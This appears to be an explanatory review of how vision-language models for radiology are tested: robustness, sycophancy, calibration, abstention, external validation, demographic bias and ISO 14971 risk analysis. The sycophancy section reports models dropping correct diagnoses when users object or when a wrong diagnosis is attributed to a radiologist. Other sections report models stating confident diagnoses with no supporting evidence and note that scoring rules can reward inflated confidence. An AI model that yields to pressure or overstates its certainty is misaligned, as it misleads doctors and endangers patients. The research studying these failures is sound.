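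Small error rates also add up when every answer has to be right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions in groups of four related prompts. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and related versions. Independent errors would explain much of that drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four in a row right 88.5% of the time. The questions were not medical, but 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which reading a scan also requires.

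The format of a question can matter as well. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven consumer systems six patients' cases twice, once with answer options and once as an open question. Graders passed one version and failed the other in 16 of 42 comparisons. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the format effect is real because the confidence interval excludes zero. But they ran each version only once, and random sampling alone would also produce some changes. Their best evidence is a single neck case, which all seven systems passed as an open question and only one passed with options. (One of the three works for FutrBridge, the firm that handles requests from companies wanting to test models on the unpublished cases.)

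### Reversing the slices of a brain MRI

*Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changes that should not matter would alter a diagnosis. The study used scans from 90 patients, half with a glioblastoma and half with a metastasis, and pathologists had confirmed every diagnosis from tissue. Each model received the slices of one MRI sequence, typically about 20, and answered "glioblastoma", "metastasis" or "unsure". One sequence used contrast dye, and the other, T2, shows swelling well.

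The researchers then reversed the order of the slices, named the two diagnoses in the opposite order, or reworded the request. They set the temperature to zero throughout. The last three columns of the table give the percentage of patients whose answer changed, including changes to or from "unsure".

| Model and sequence | Original accuracy | Slices reversed | Labels swapped | Request reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
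| Gemini 2.5 Pro, contrast | 80.0% | 11.1% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, T2 | 63.3% | 21.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4, contrast | 72.2% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4, T2 | 52.2% | 14.4% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, contrast | 60.0% | 7.8% | 14.4% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, T2 | 45.6% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| MedGemma 27B, contrast | 63.6% | 23.9% | 59.1% | 19.3% |
| MedGemma 27B, T2 | 47.8% | 48.9% | 67.8% | 27.8% |

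MedGemma, the only medical model, was by far the least stable. When the two labels swapped places, it changed 59% of its diagnoses on the contrast images. Random guessing between the labels would have changed about half, since MedGemma had originally answered "unsure" for only 2.3% of patients. On the T2 images, it had diagnosed 43 patients correctly before the swap, but afterward it no longer diagnosed 24 of them correctly.

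GPT-5.4's changes on the contrast images are harder to interpret. It changed 5 of 90 answers after each of the three edits, but Khoramfar and colleagues don't report repeating the original request unchanged, so some of those answers might have changed without an edit. The missing control matters much less for MedGemma, whose answers on the same images changed three times as often after label swapping as after rewording.

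Comparing accuracy alone can hide this instability. When the researchers reversed the order of the T2 slices, GPT-5.4 changed 13 diagnoses, losing 3 correct ones and gaining 10, so its accuracy rose from 52% to 60%. The model was probably close to guessing on many of these patients, but a developer who saw only the totals might conclude that reversed slices work better. Reversing the order leaves left and right unchanged within each image, yet GPT-5.4 switched its answer about which side of the brain the tumour was on in 20.5% of the T2 cases.

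If a hospital fixed the slice order and the prompt wording, it would get nearly the same answer every time, but for some patients that answer would still depend on an arbitrary choice of format. It would be more useful to run each case with the slices in several orders and have a radiologist review any case where the diagnosis changes.

In a further experiment, Khoramfar and colleagues removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it. The models should then have answered "unsure", as a neuroradiologist did for all 30 reduced scans in a blinded check. MedGemma still named a type of tumour for 76.1% of the contrast scans, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 58.9% and GPT-5.4 for 26.7%. The rates were lower on T2 images. An explicit instruction to answer "unsure" when the evidence was insufficient lowered GPT-5.4's rate on the contrast scans to 20.0% and barely affected its answers on complete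 scans. Such an instruction is easy to add and worth including, but it does not eliminate unsupported diagnoses.

### Giving way to a mistaken suggestion

Users often mention a diagnosis they already suspect, and a wrong suggestion can cause the model to get a case wrong that it would otherwise get right. Training probably contributes, because developers tune chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like agreement.

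In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) gave five chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 200 cases about the teeth and jaws. Half came with an image and half were text only. With no diagnosis suggested in the prompt, the chatbots' accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 65.0%. Accuracy fell to between 28.5% and 44.0% when the prompt added that a specialist radiologist favoured a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Cases with images were affected about as much as those without.

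Every suggestion in this test was wrong, so the test measured how strongly the chatbots defer. To learn whether deferring does harm on average, testers would have to mix in correct suggestions. A doctor would also reconsider if a specialist disagreed, and a chatbot that is right about 60% of the time would often do well to accept the specialist's view. But a second opinion is most valuable when the first one is wrong, and a chatbot that simply agrees makes the doctor's mistake look confirmed.

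Models also change their answers when the user claims no expertise. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had a scripted user contradict four small open models after they correctly answered yes-or-no radiology questions. The models abandoned 80.1% of 6,488 correct answers, usually at the first objection. In one script, the user insisted without citing any authority or giving new evidence, and MedGemma 4B still abandoned at least 97% of its correct answers. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in conversations about diagnosis. Patients who only disagreed changed the model's leading diagnosis more often than most patients who proposed a different one.

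In some conversations, Ahmed and colleagues' scripted user also attached a crude fake prescription that stated the wrong answer. With the insistent script, the prescription raised the share of correct answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned from 45.9% to 89.6%. With a script that cited specialists, it lowered the share that Qwen3-VL-8B abandoned from 77.7% to 50.9%, perhaps because the fake prescription led the model to rely more on the scan. In 915 conversations, a model dismissed the prescription and still gave the right answer, but it later abandoned that answer in 40% of them. Dismissing the prescription is therefore a poor sign that a model will keep its answer.

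Results also depend heavily on the script used to pressure the model. In *To Agree or To Be Right?*, Aranya and Desai (2026) told six open models that a senior radiologist, a panel of radiologists or official guidelines contradicted their answers. None of Qwen3-VL-8B's correct answers survived all three kinds of pressure, although it was the most resistant of the four models that Ahmed and colleagues tested. The most resistant model in Aranya and Desai's study kept only 30.3% of its correct answers on VQA-RAD, and it scored worse than the medical models on an indirect measure of invented content. Six models are too few to establish that resistance to pressure is associated with inventing content.

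Users can avoid some of this by asking for the model's reading before giving their own. Hospital software could enforce that order and save the first answer, so that a later change is visible.

### Radiology's Last Exam

A lab at Ashoka University in India has tracked both accuracy and confidence across successive versions of one test. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in September 2025 with 50 difficult cases (24 CT images, 13 MRI images and 13 X-rays). Two experienced radiologists chose cases that had one clear diagnosis and could be diagnosed without other tests. Readers saw the image without a patient history and gave one diagnosis, as specific as possible. An exact answer earned 1 point and a partly correct one earned 0.5.

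Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83%, and four trainees averaged 45%. GPT-5 scored highest among the models at 30%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 29%, OpenAI's o3 at 23%, Grok-4 at 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 1%. Longer reasoning hardly helped. When Datta and colleagues ran GPT-5 through its API at low, medium and high effort, it scored 25%, 25% and 26%, while the average response time rose from about 10 seconds to 66.

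Each model also took the test three times. Agreement between GPT-5's runs was substantial, with an average kappa of 0.64. Claude Opus 4.1's kappa was about zero, which Datta and colleagues call poor repeatability, but nearly all of its answers were wrong, and kappa means little when almost every score is the same. They also compared scores instead of diagnoses, so a model that named a different wrong disease in each run would count as consistent. Even GPT-5's kappa may therefore overstate its consistency.

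The lab read the models' written reasoning and sorted the errors into six types. The examples are from GPT-5.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Missed finding | It overlooked a ureterocele, a ballooning of the tube from the kidney where it enters the bladder. |
| Invented finding | In the same case it reported cysts in two normal kidneys and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. |
| Wrong location | It noticed a cyst in the chest but not that the cyst was in the heart. |
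| Wrong interpretation | It saw that the collarbone was raised but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder instead of a dislocated joint at the end of the collarbone. |
| Stopping too early | It settled on another brain disease in a case of Joubert syndrome, a rare malformation, after considering only one affected area. |
| Conclusion that contradicts the findings | It described signs of overinflated lungs and then called the X-ray normal. |

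The lab added four biases that can contribute to any of these errors: sticking to a first guess, favouring familiar diseases, ignoring part of the image, and following the framing of the prompt. In one foot case, GPT-5 identified two abnormal connections between bones but named only one in its answer, probably because the prompt asked for a single diagnosis, so the test design partly explains the error. The taxonomy is useful as a checklist, but it includes no counts, so readers can't tell which errors are most common.

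On 20 November 2025 the lab reported on the same 50 cases in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% through the web, only three points out of 50 more than the trainees. Three runs through the programming interface scored 29.5, 26 and 30 points, or 57% on average. Datta and colleagues describe this as stable, but the best and worst runs differed by 8 percentage points, and the model could have reached similar totals by getting different cases right each time.

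The first version of the test told the models not to express uncertainty, so it could not measure whether they were less confident when they were likely to be wrong. The 2026 version has 200 cases and asks for a confidence rating from 0 to 4, or "I don't know". At full confidence, a correct answer earns full points and a wrong answer loses the same number, while "I don't know" scores zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a panel of radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

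Readers with very different accuracies can get similar scores on these totals. Each case is worth up to 10 points. A reader who answered every case with full confidence would get 758 points from about 138 right answers and 62 wrong ones. Another could get nearly the same total from 76 right answers and 124 replies of "I don't know". The first reader would be much more dangerous to rely on without checking.

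Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, almost level with the radiologists, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to pass to a person. Many open and medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The lab says several models would have scored much better by declining more often. It plans to add new models as they appear. Some of the leading models already have successors, including Claude Fable 5.1, which Lynch tested on skin lesions.

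The cases are deliberately hard, so none of these scores predicts accuracy in an ordinary clinic, where many scans are normal and most diseases are common. The first version also gave readers one image and no history, and its results rest on four people per group. Hard cases are still useful for testing whether a model recognises its limits, but they also exaggerate overconfidence, because a reader whose confidence is about right on everyday work will look too sure on cases that fool people. Doctors were also overconfident in an Israeli study of difficult X-rays, where they were right about 37% of the time while their confidence stayed near 80% (גואטה, 2026, *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה*).

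### Measuring calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 diagnoses with 80% confidence each, about 80 of them are correct.

A common measure is the expected calibration error. Testers group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 22 are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the error is

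0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points.

Besides having a low calibration error, a model needs to state higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. In Geduk and colleagues' test, stated confidence did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect answers once the prompt attributed the wrong diagnosis to a radiologist.

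A chatbot normally produces "90% confident" the same way as the rest of its text, by choosing likely tokens, so nothing forces the number to match a measured error rate. A developer can instead ask the same question ten times and use the share of matching answers as the confidence. This catches cases where the model's answers vary, but not those where it gives the same wrong answer every time.

Asking models from several companies has a similar weakness. In ClinEdge, most of the seven systems chose the same wrong option in 9 of 11 multiple-choice cases. Sharma and colleagues had taken some of the wrong options from the systems' own earlier answers, which made agreement more likely. But all seven systems failed 11 of the 32 cases, often by missing the same finding, and the failing answers expressed no uncertainty.

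### When a system should decline

Abstention means declining to answer and passing the case to a person. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and declining earns 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, its expected value is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c.

This is greater than zero when p + pc > c, or

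p > c ÷ (1 + c).

If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, c is 3, and the system should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. With an 80% chance of being right, answering gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, while with a 70% chance it loses an average of 0.2. If c is 9, the threshold rises to 90%.

Declining to answer also has a downside when a radiologist is busy or a patient has to wait. If declining loses d points, the threshold falls to (c − d) ÷ (1 + c). With c at 3 and d at 0.2, that is 70%. The harm of an error also varies by diagnosis, so a clinic would probably want more certainty before telling a patient that a mole is harmless than before recommending a biopsy.

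By this rule, the scoring in the 2026 version of Radiology's Last Exam is lenient. A confident wrong answer loses as many points as a confident right answer gains, so c is 1 and answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. If gains and losses are equal at every confidence level, a model that is 55% sure gets its best expected score by claiming full confidence. Tuning a model to maximise the score could therefore make its intermediate confidence ratings reflect its actual confidence less accurately.

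A hospital can't simply use the model's stated confidence as p in the rule. Suppose the stated confidence is 80% for a group of cases, but only 60% of the answers are right. With c at 3, the rule appears to favour answering, with an expected gain of 0.2 points per case, but the actual result is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, a loss of 0.6 points per case. The hospital first has to collect local cases with known diagnoses, group the model's answers by stated confidence, and use the observed accuracy in each group as p.

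Checking that a group of answers is more than 75% accurate can take hundreds of cases. If 80 of 100 answers in the group are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 71% to 87%, so the hospital can't be sure it exceeds 75%. With 320 right out of 400, the range narrows to about 76% to 84%.

The cases have to be local because the same system's positive results are right far less often where the disease is rare. A model that states 90% confidence everywhere could therefore be well calibrated in one clinic and badly overconfident in another. The cases should also use the hospital's own scanners, slice order and prompt, and include the diagnoses that doctors type into their requests, since a wrong suggestion can make the confidence figure uninformative. The hospital has to check again when the supplier releases a new version of the model.

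## Testing on stored cases from several hospitals

A hospital can do much of this checking on scans it already holds from past patients whose diagnoses later became clear. Such tests are quick, and a wrong answer harms nobody because the patients have already had their care. A result from one hospital may not hold at another, so external validation should include several hospitals.

### Setting up the test

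Testers need to fix the intended use, the model version and the prompt before they see any results, because the wording of a prompt can greatly change a score. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked HuatuoGPT-Vision, an open medical model, whether chest X-rays showed a nodule. With a prompt that asked for yes or no and a brief explanation, it found 1 of 432 nodules. With a prompt that asked for a single word, it found 79%. False alarms rose by about as much, so the model was answering yes more often without getting better at recognising nodules. If the prompt were not fixed in advance, a developer could try both and advertise the 79%.

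The model version matters because a supplier can change the model behind a chat website at any time. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and two other products through their websites, so nobody can repeat that part of the test exactly. They later added Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, with fixed settings that others could reproduce.

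The questions in that test came from public exams and teaching sites, and Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 85.9% of the 198 that had images. It scored only 51% to 57% on Radiology's Last Exam, which is deliberately difficult. Both scores depend on the choice of cases. The fairest sample is every eligible patient in order of arrival, such as all adults who had a head CT in the emergency department from 1 March onwards. This sample includes normal scans, blurred scans and patients with several diseases at once. Teaching collections leave out most of these.

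*A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2026) measured how much the source of the cases matters by comparing ten models on 360 cases from Eurorad, a public teaching collection, and 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital. Rare diseases made up 46% of the teaching cases and 9% of the routine ones. Each model received the patient's history and a few images and listed five diagnoses, which radiologists scored from 0 to 3. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.14 on the teaching cases, against 0.48 for InternVL3-78B, a Chinese open model, but led only by 0.79 to 0.75 on the routine ones.

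Some of o3's lead may have come from training on Eurorad's public pages, and InternVL3 may have benefited from the hospital's Chinese text. Chinese is unlikely to be the main reason for o3's lower score, though. When Wu and colleagues translated the routine histories into English and supplied them without images, o3 did worse than with the Chinese originals, perhaps because the translation lost details. Radiologists drew the routine cases at random, 40 from each of nine specialties, so the sample doesn't reflect the hospital's real mix of patients.

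Testers should also keep the cases private. Wu and colleagues used unpublished hospital cases but have since released them, which makes them less useful for testing future models.

Someone who hasn't seen the model's answer has to establish the reference standard for each case. Wu and colleagues used tissue results where they existed, and senior radiologists' judgement for conditions that can be diagnosed from imaging alone, such as an aneurysm. For infections and inflammation, they also used laboratory results or discharge summaries. Old radiology reports are a weaker standard, because a model that repeats the radiologist's mistake is marked correct.

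Scorers should not know which system wrote each answer. Wu and colleagues removed the models' names and shuffled the answers, and their two radiologists first scored 50 cases separately to check that they agreed (a kappa of 0.78). The scoring rule also needs thought, because it can hide dangerous errors. In this study, a complete diagnosis earned 3 points, multiplied by 1.0 if it was first in the list, 0.8 if it was second and so on, and only the highest-scoring of the five answers counted. A complete diagnosis in second place therefore earned 2.4 points even if the first answer was dangerously wrong.

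### Selected images and whole scans

Many benchmarks supply a few key images that a radiologist has picked, while a model in a hospital would have to search the whole scan. Wu and colleagues tested both situations on their routine cases. They exported each CT or MRI scan as video, with a median of 163 frames per case, and gave the models either every frame or about one in five. The table shows the results for the four commercial models.

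| Mean score (0 to 3) | History only | History and key images | History and one frame in five | History and every frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Eight of the ten models could process every frame, and all eight scored 5% to 31% lower than they had with the key images. Gemini 2.5 did no better with the whole scan than with no images. GPT-4o's average score fell by only 0.08 points, but its score rose in 31% of cases and fell in 36%.

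Wu and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to find the informative slices. Video compression may also have removed detail, and testing the key images after the same compression would help separate the two explanations. The whole-scan test was too easy in one respect, because a radiologist had set the brightness and contrast of each video to suit the disease, which nobody can do before the patient has a diagnosis.

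All four commercial models are now old. Newer ones may have narrowed the gap, but a benchmark made only of key images cannot show whether they have.

### Results for each disease

A single accuracy figure can hide total failure on one disease. Kale and Bajwa tested five open models on seven findings in ChestX-ray14, a public collection of chest X-rays, using 432 X-rays with each finding and 432 without it. One model answered "no" almost every time. The table gives the other four models' overall accuracy and, for four of the findings, the share of positive X-rays they detected.

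| | MedGemma 4B | Lingshu 7B | HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 69.8% | 62.0% | 53.4% | 51.8% |
| Atelectasis detected | 94.7% | 63.2% | 48.4% | 1.9% |
| Enlarged heart detected | 73.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% | 29.2% |
| Nodule detected | 43.3% | 53.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Pneumothorax detected | 37.7% | 67.1% | 0% | 0% |

A hospital that chose a model by overall accuracy would pick MedGemma over Lingshu, even though MedGemma missed 62% of the pneumothoraces and Lingshu missed 33%. MedGemma's high score on atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) also overstates how well it recognizes the condition, because it reported atelectasis on 68% of the films without it.

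HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL found no pneumothorax. Qwen2.5-VL would correctly describe the sign of a pneumothorax and then report it as absent. Software had extracted the ChestX-ray14 labels from old reports, so Kale and Bajwa repeated the test on a second collection in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. Both models again found 0 of 432. A version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times larger found 19 of the original 432, so a hospital could not have solved the problem by switching to the larger model.

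Testers therefore need a confusion matrix for the intended use, and separate results for each disease, body region, side, scanner, hospital and patient group.

### Why results change between hospitals

Scanners and settings differ between hospitals, so the same disease can look brighter, sharper or noisier. A specialist centre sees more advanced disease than a small clinic, and its patients may be older or sicker. According to Scientist Live's *New scientific review gives medical imaging foundation models a clinical reality test*, Chinese researchers who reviewed the field in July 2026 warn that a model can perform worse when any of these conditions differ from those in training. Researchers call this dataset shift.

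A model can also rely on incidental cues. Suppose testers pool 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals, which print different marks in the corner of the film. Hospital A treats sicker patients, and 400 of its films show pneumonia, compared with 50 from Hospital B. A program that reads only the mark, and reports pneumonia on every film from Hospital A and none from Hospital B, has a sensitivity of 400 ÷ 450, or 89%, and a specificity of 950 ÷ 1,550, or 61%. Within either hospital, the program cannot tell which patients have pneumonia, but its pooled results look like those of a mediocre but useful system. Separate results for each hospital would show this failure. The program would also have no basis for a diagnosis at a third hospital that used another mark.

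Treatment can leave cues too. Some ChestX-ray14 films labelled as pneumothorax show a chest drain that doctors had already inserted to treat it. Kale and Bajwa trained linear probes on the models' internal numbers and measured how often a probe ranked a film with a pneumothorax above one without. For Lingshu the figure was 79% on all films but only 60% when the positive films had no drain, against 50% for guessing. The drain-free group had only 92 films, identified by a model. On the second collection, where radiologists had outlined the air, the figure was 85%, so the drain was probably one cue among several. A system that depended on the drain would miss pneumothorax in untreated patients, who most need an alarm.

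### Differences between patient groups

*Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* cites a count of at least 29 sources of bias in the imaging pipeline alone. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured demographic bias on five collections of chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They mainly tested CheXzero, which was trained on X-rays and their reports but returns scores instead of written answers.

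On a large collection of X-rays from Boston, CheXzero wrongly labelled ill patients as healthy more often if they were female, aged 18 to 40, or Black, and even more often if they were Black women. On the Spanish collection, Yang and colleagues compared miss rates for 48 findings. Rates for women and men differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 findings, and rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 differed by more than 20 points for 45. On a set of 666 X-rays from Stanford, the model's gaps between groups were larger than those of three radiologists.

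The most extreme figures are unreliable. For one finding, a breathing tube in the neck, the age gap was 100 points, but only 163 images showed it. If young adults had their usual share of the collection, about 14 of those images came from them. Yang and colleagues also found that groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms. This pattern would occur if the model gave some groups lower scores overall and the same threshold was applied to everyone. In that case, separate thresholds might reduce the gap.

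There is less evidence of such gaps in models that write answers. Kale and Bajwa gave each sex and age group the same mix of findings and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of comparisons. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026), Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues changed the race and sex in the written histories of 286 quiz cases and gave them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They conclude that the models showed racial bias because 10 of 216 comparisons between racial groups were significant at the 5% level, but chance alone would produce about 11. The images stayed the same, so the test could show whether the stated race or sex changed the diagnosis, but not whether the models read some groups' scans less well.

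Large accuracy gaps between patient groups can be avoided. *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI* (2026), which introduces BiasCareVL, reports that the model's accuracy on chest X-rays differed by at most 1.2 percentage points between three racial groups and 5.7 points between age groups. Three unaided experts had age gaps of 11.8 to 14.4 points. But a model that is equally accurate for two groups can still harm one more than the other, just as two equally accurate systems can cause different amounts of harm.

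### How many cases are enough

If a system makes an error with probability p on each case, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can set this chance to 5% and solve for p, which gives the highest error rate that a clean result leaves plausible. For large n the answer is close to

p = 3 ÷ n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

GPT-5.5 placed no boxes on the wrong side in the 56 queries described earlier, but its true rate of side errors could still be as high as about 5% (3 ÷ 56). To rule out a rate above 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 cases without an error. If they found one error in 3,000 cases, they could rule out only rates above about 0.16%.

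Testing a system on a rare disease is difficult because it is hard to find enough patients who have it. Horseshoe kidney, for example, occurs in 1 person in 500. The table shows how many patients with the condition a system must identify without a miss to rule out a given miss rate, and how many people a hospital would have to scan to find those patients.

| Miss rate to rule out | Patients with a horseshoe kidney, none missed | Consecutive patients to scan |
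|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 30,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 150,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,500,000 |

Situs inversus occurs in 1 person in 10,000, so testing even to the 5% limit would take 600,000 patients. Testers therefore have to search the records of several hospitals for known cases. They can use these cases to measure sensitivity, but not how often an alarm would be right in ordinary use.

The rule assumes independent cases, and ten questions about one scan provide less evidence than ten questions about different patients. It also has to be applied to each group separately. If 3,000 cases with no errors come equally from ten scanners, the 300 from each scanner are enough to rule out only an error rate above 1% on that machine. The same arithmetic puts an upper limit on sensitivity when a system misses every case. Qwen2.5-VL found 0 of 432 pneumothoraces, so its true sensitivity on films like those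 is probably below 0.7%.

### Neuro-VL

The strongest case for specialised training so far is Neuro-VL, a University of Michigan model for CT and MRI studies of the head and neck. In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) assembled 961,683 studies from about 440,000 patients and trained the model on 911,506 of them. They held back all studies from July 2025 onwards, along with the same patients' earlier studies, so that no patient appeared in both training and testing.

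Neuro-VL learned from whole studies instead of selected images. Its encoder relates patches within neighbouring slices, then across each scan, and then across all the scans in a study. Software still shrinks each scan to 48 slices of 224 by 224 pixels, which may lose fine detail.

Zhao and colleagues tested Neuro-VL with 31,975 questions about held-out Michigan cases and 24 public collections covering 21 countries. They divided the questions into 17 combinations of task and data source. Neuro-VL beat GPT-5.4 on 16 of these, with an average lead of 15.9 percentage points across all 17. On diagnosis questions about head CT, it scored 84.6% on the Michigan cases and 85.3% on an outside collection called CTRG, so there was no sign of a drop on outside data for that task.

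It was also much harder to mislead. Zhao and colleagues tested the models on normal scans with prompts that assumed a disease, and on scans of gliomas (a type of brain tumour) or strokes with prompts that gave either the right or the wrong diagnosis.

| Acceptable answers | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scan, neutral prompt | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Normal scan, prompt assumes a disease | 95.6% | 64.1% |
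| Tumour or stroke, correct diagnosis in prompt | 95.1% | 99.6% |
| Tumour or stroke, wrong diagnosis in prompt | 90.2% | 44.5% |

GPT-5.4 could have scored 99.6% by repeating the prompt. Neuro-VL's training included examples in which the right response was to correct a false assumption, so its stability comes partly from training on this task. The result is still encouraging, because other developers could add similar examples.

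The results are good evidence that a model trained on one health system's records can beat a general-purpose model on scans from elsewhere, though GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model. They are weaker evidence of how often Neuro-VL would be right in a clinic. OpenAI's GPT-5 models wrote its training questions and many of the test questions from radiologists' reports, so Neuro-VL may have benefited from training on questions in a similar style. Repeating the test without images would show how much. For collections with outlined lesions, Zhao and colleagues used only lesions larger than the median, which left out the small ones that are hardest for models.

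Accuracy also varied between the outside collections. Neuro-VL's diagnoses were correct for 96.5% of 143 studies of vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour of the balance nerve, but for only 41.9% of a set of 43 studies of brain metastases. On 500 meningiomas, which are usually benign tumours of the brain's lining, it scored 63.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 66.0%. Neuro-VL's average lead is therefore a poor guide for a hospital that sees many patients with meningioma.

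No doctors answered the same questions, so the test doesn't show whether Neuro-VL is better or worse than a radiologist. Zhao and colleagues describe the evaluation as controlled and retrospective, and they have begun a study with clinicians. They have published the model for non-commercial use, so other hospitals can try it on their own stored cases.

### Reporting standards and missing tests

Readers can judge a test only if the researchers say exactly what they did, and three checklists set out what to include. STARD-AI applies to studies of diagnostic accuracy. Researchers who follow it describe how they selected patients and data, which system they tested, how they set the reference standard, and what they did about bias. CLAIM is specific to medical imaging and covers where the data came from, how researchers divided it between training and testing, how they built the model, and whether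 they tested it on outside data. TRIPOD-LLM is for language models in healthcare, and adds details such as the model version, the prompts, the settings and how people judged the written answers. (Trials with patients have their own standards.)

Following a checklist doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion. Horiuchi and colleagues followed STARD-AI but still inferred racial bias from only as many significant results as chance would produce. They did report how many comparisons they made and that they had not corrected for multiple comparisons, so readers can spot the problem.

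Many evaluations omit necessary tests. In *Trustworthiness Evaluation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan, Karimi and colleagues (2026) found 34 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to March 2026 that examined at least one aspect of trustworthiness, such as robustness, fairness or calibration. Fourteen tested robustness, nine tested for invented content, and six tested performance on data unlike the training data. Four compared patient groups, two measured calibration, and two addressed safety. Only five checked whether the model relied on the image.

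Sadanandan and colleagues propose MiTEC, a minimum checklist of eight items to help authors, reviewers and regulators assess more than accuracy. Their counts probably understate the gaps in the field, because the review excluded studies that measured only accuracy.

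## Listing the possible failures and deciding which block release

Tests on stored cases measure how often a system fails, but someone still has to decide which failures are bad enough to stop its release. Medical device makers do this with a failure analysis, in which they list what could go wrong, estimate the harm, add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The international standard for this work is ISO 14971. Its method suits vision-language models well, although its newest guidance on machine learning excludes them.

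### From hazard to remaining risk

ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation as a circumstance that exposes people to it. Suppose a system drafts a chest X-ray report and places a collapsed right lung on the left. This error is the hazard. The hazardous situation arises when a doctor relies on that report to treat the patient, and the harm occurs if the doctor puts a chest drain into the healthy left side. A maker can try to prevent the error, catch it before the report goes out, or get the doctor to check the film before inserting the drain.

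Risk, in the standard's terms, combines the probability of harm with its severity. Jos van Vroonhoven of Philips led the working group behind the standard. Makers can split the probability into two parts, explains van Vroonhoven, in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Makers often plot the result on a chart of severity, from minor to fatal, against probability, from improbable to frequent. They have to include mild harms, because a frequent mild harm can be a greater risk than a severe one that almost never happens.

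The maker then chooses controls in a fixed order of preference. The best option is to remove the hazard by design, for example with software that cannot send a question until an image is attached. The next best is a protective measure, such as an automatic check that holds back a suspicious report. Warnings, instructions and training come last. Google's notice that MedGemma's outputs need independent verification is a warning, so a developer who relied on it alone would be using the weakest type of control.

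With the controls in place, the maker estimates the remaining risk, called the residual risk. If it is still too high and no further control is practicable, the maker can weigh it against the device's benefits. If the benefits don't outweigh it, the maker has to change the device, narrow its intended use or abandon it.

The maker also has to judge all the residual risks together, and van Vroonhoven notes that a single control may guard against several of them. In an X-ray department, the same radiologist may be the safeguard against a wrong side, a wrong disease and an invented finding. A badly overloaded shift would then make all three errors more likely to be missed.

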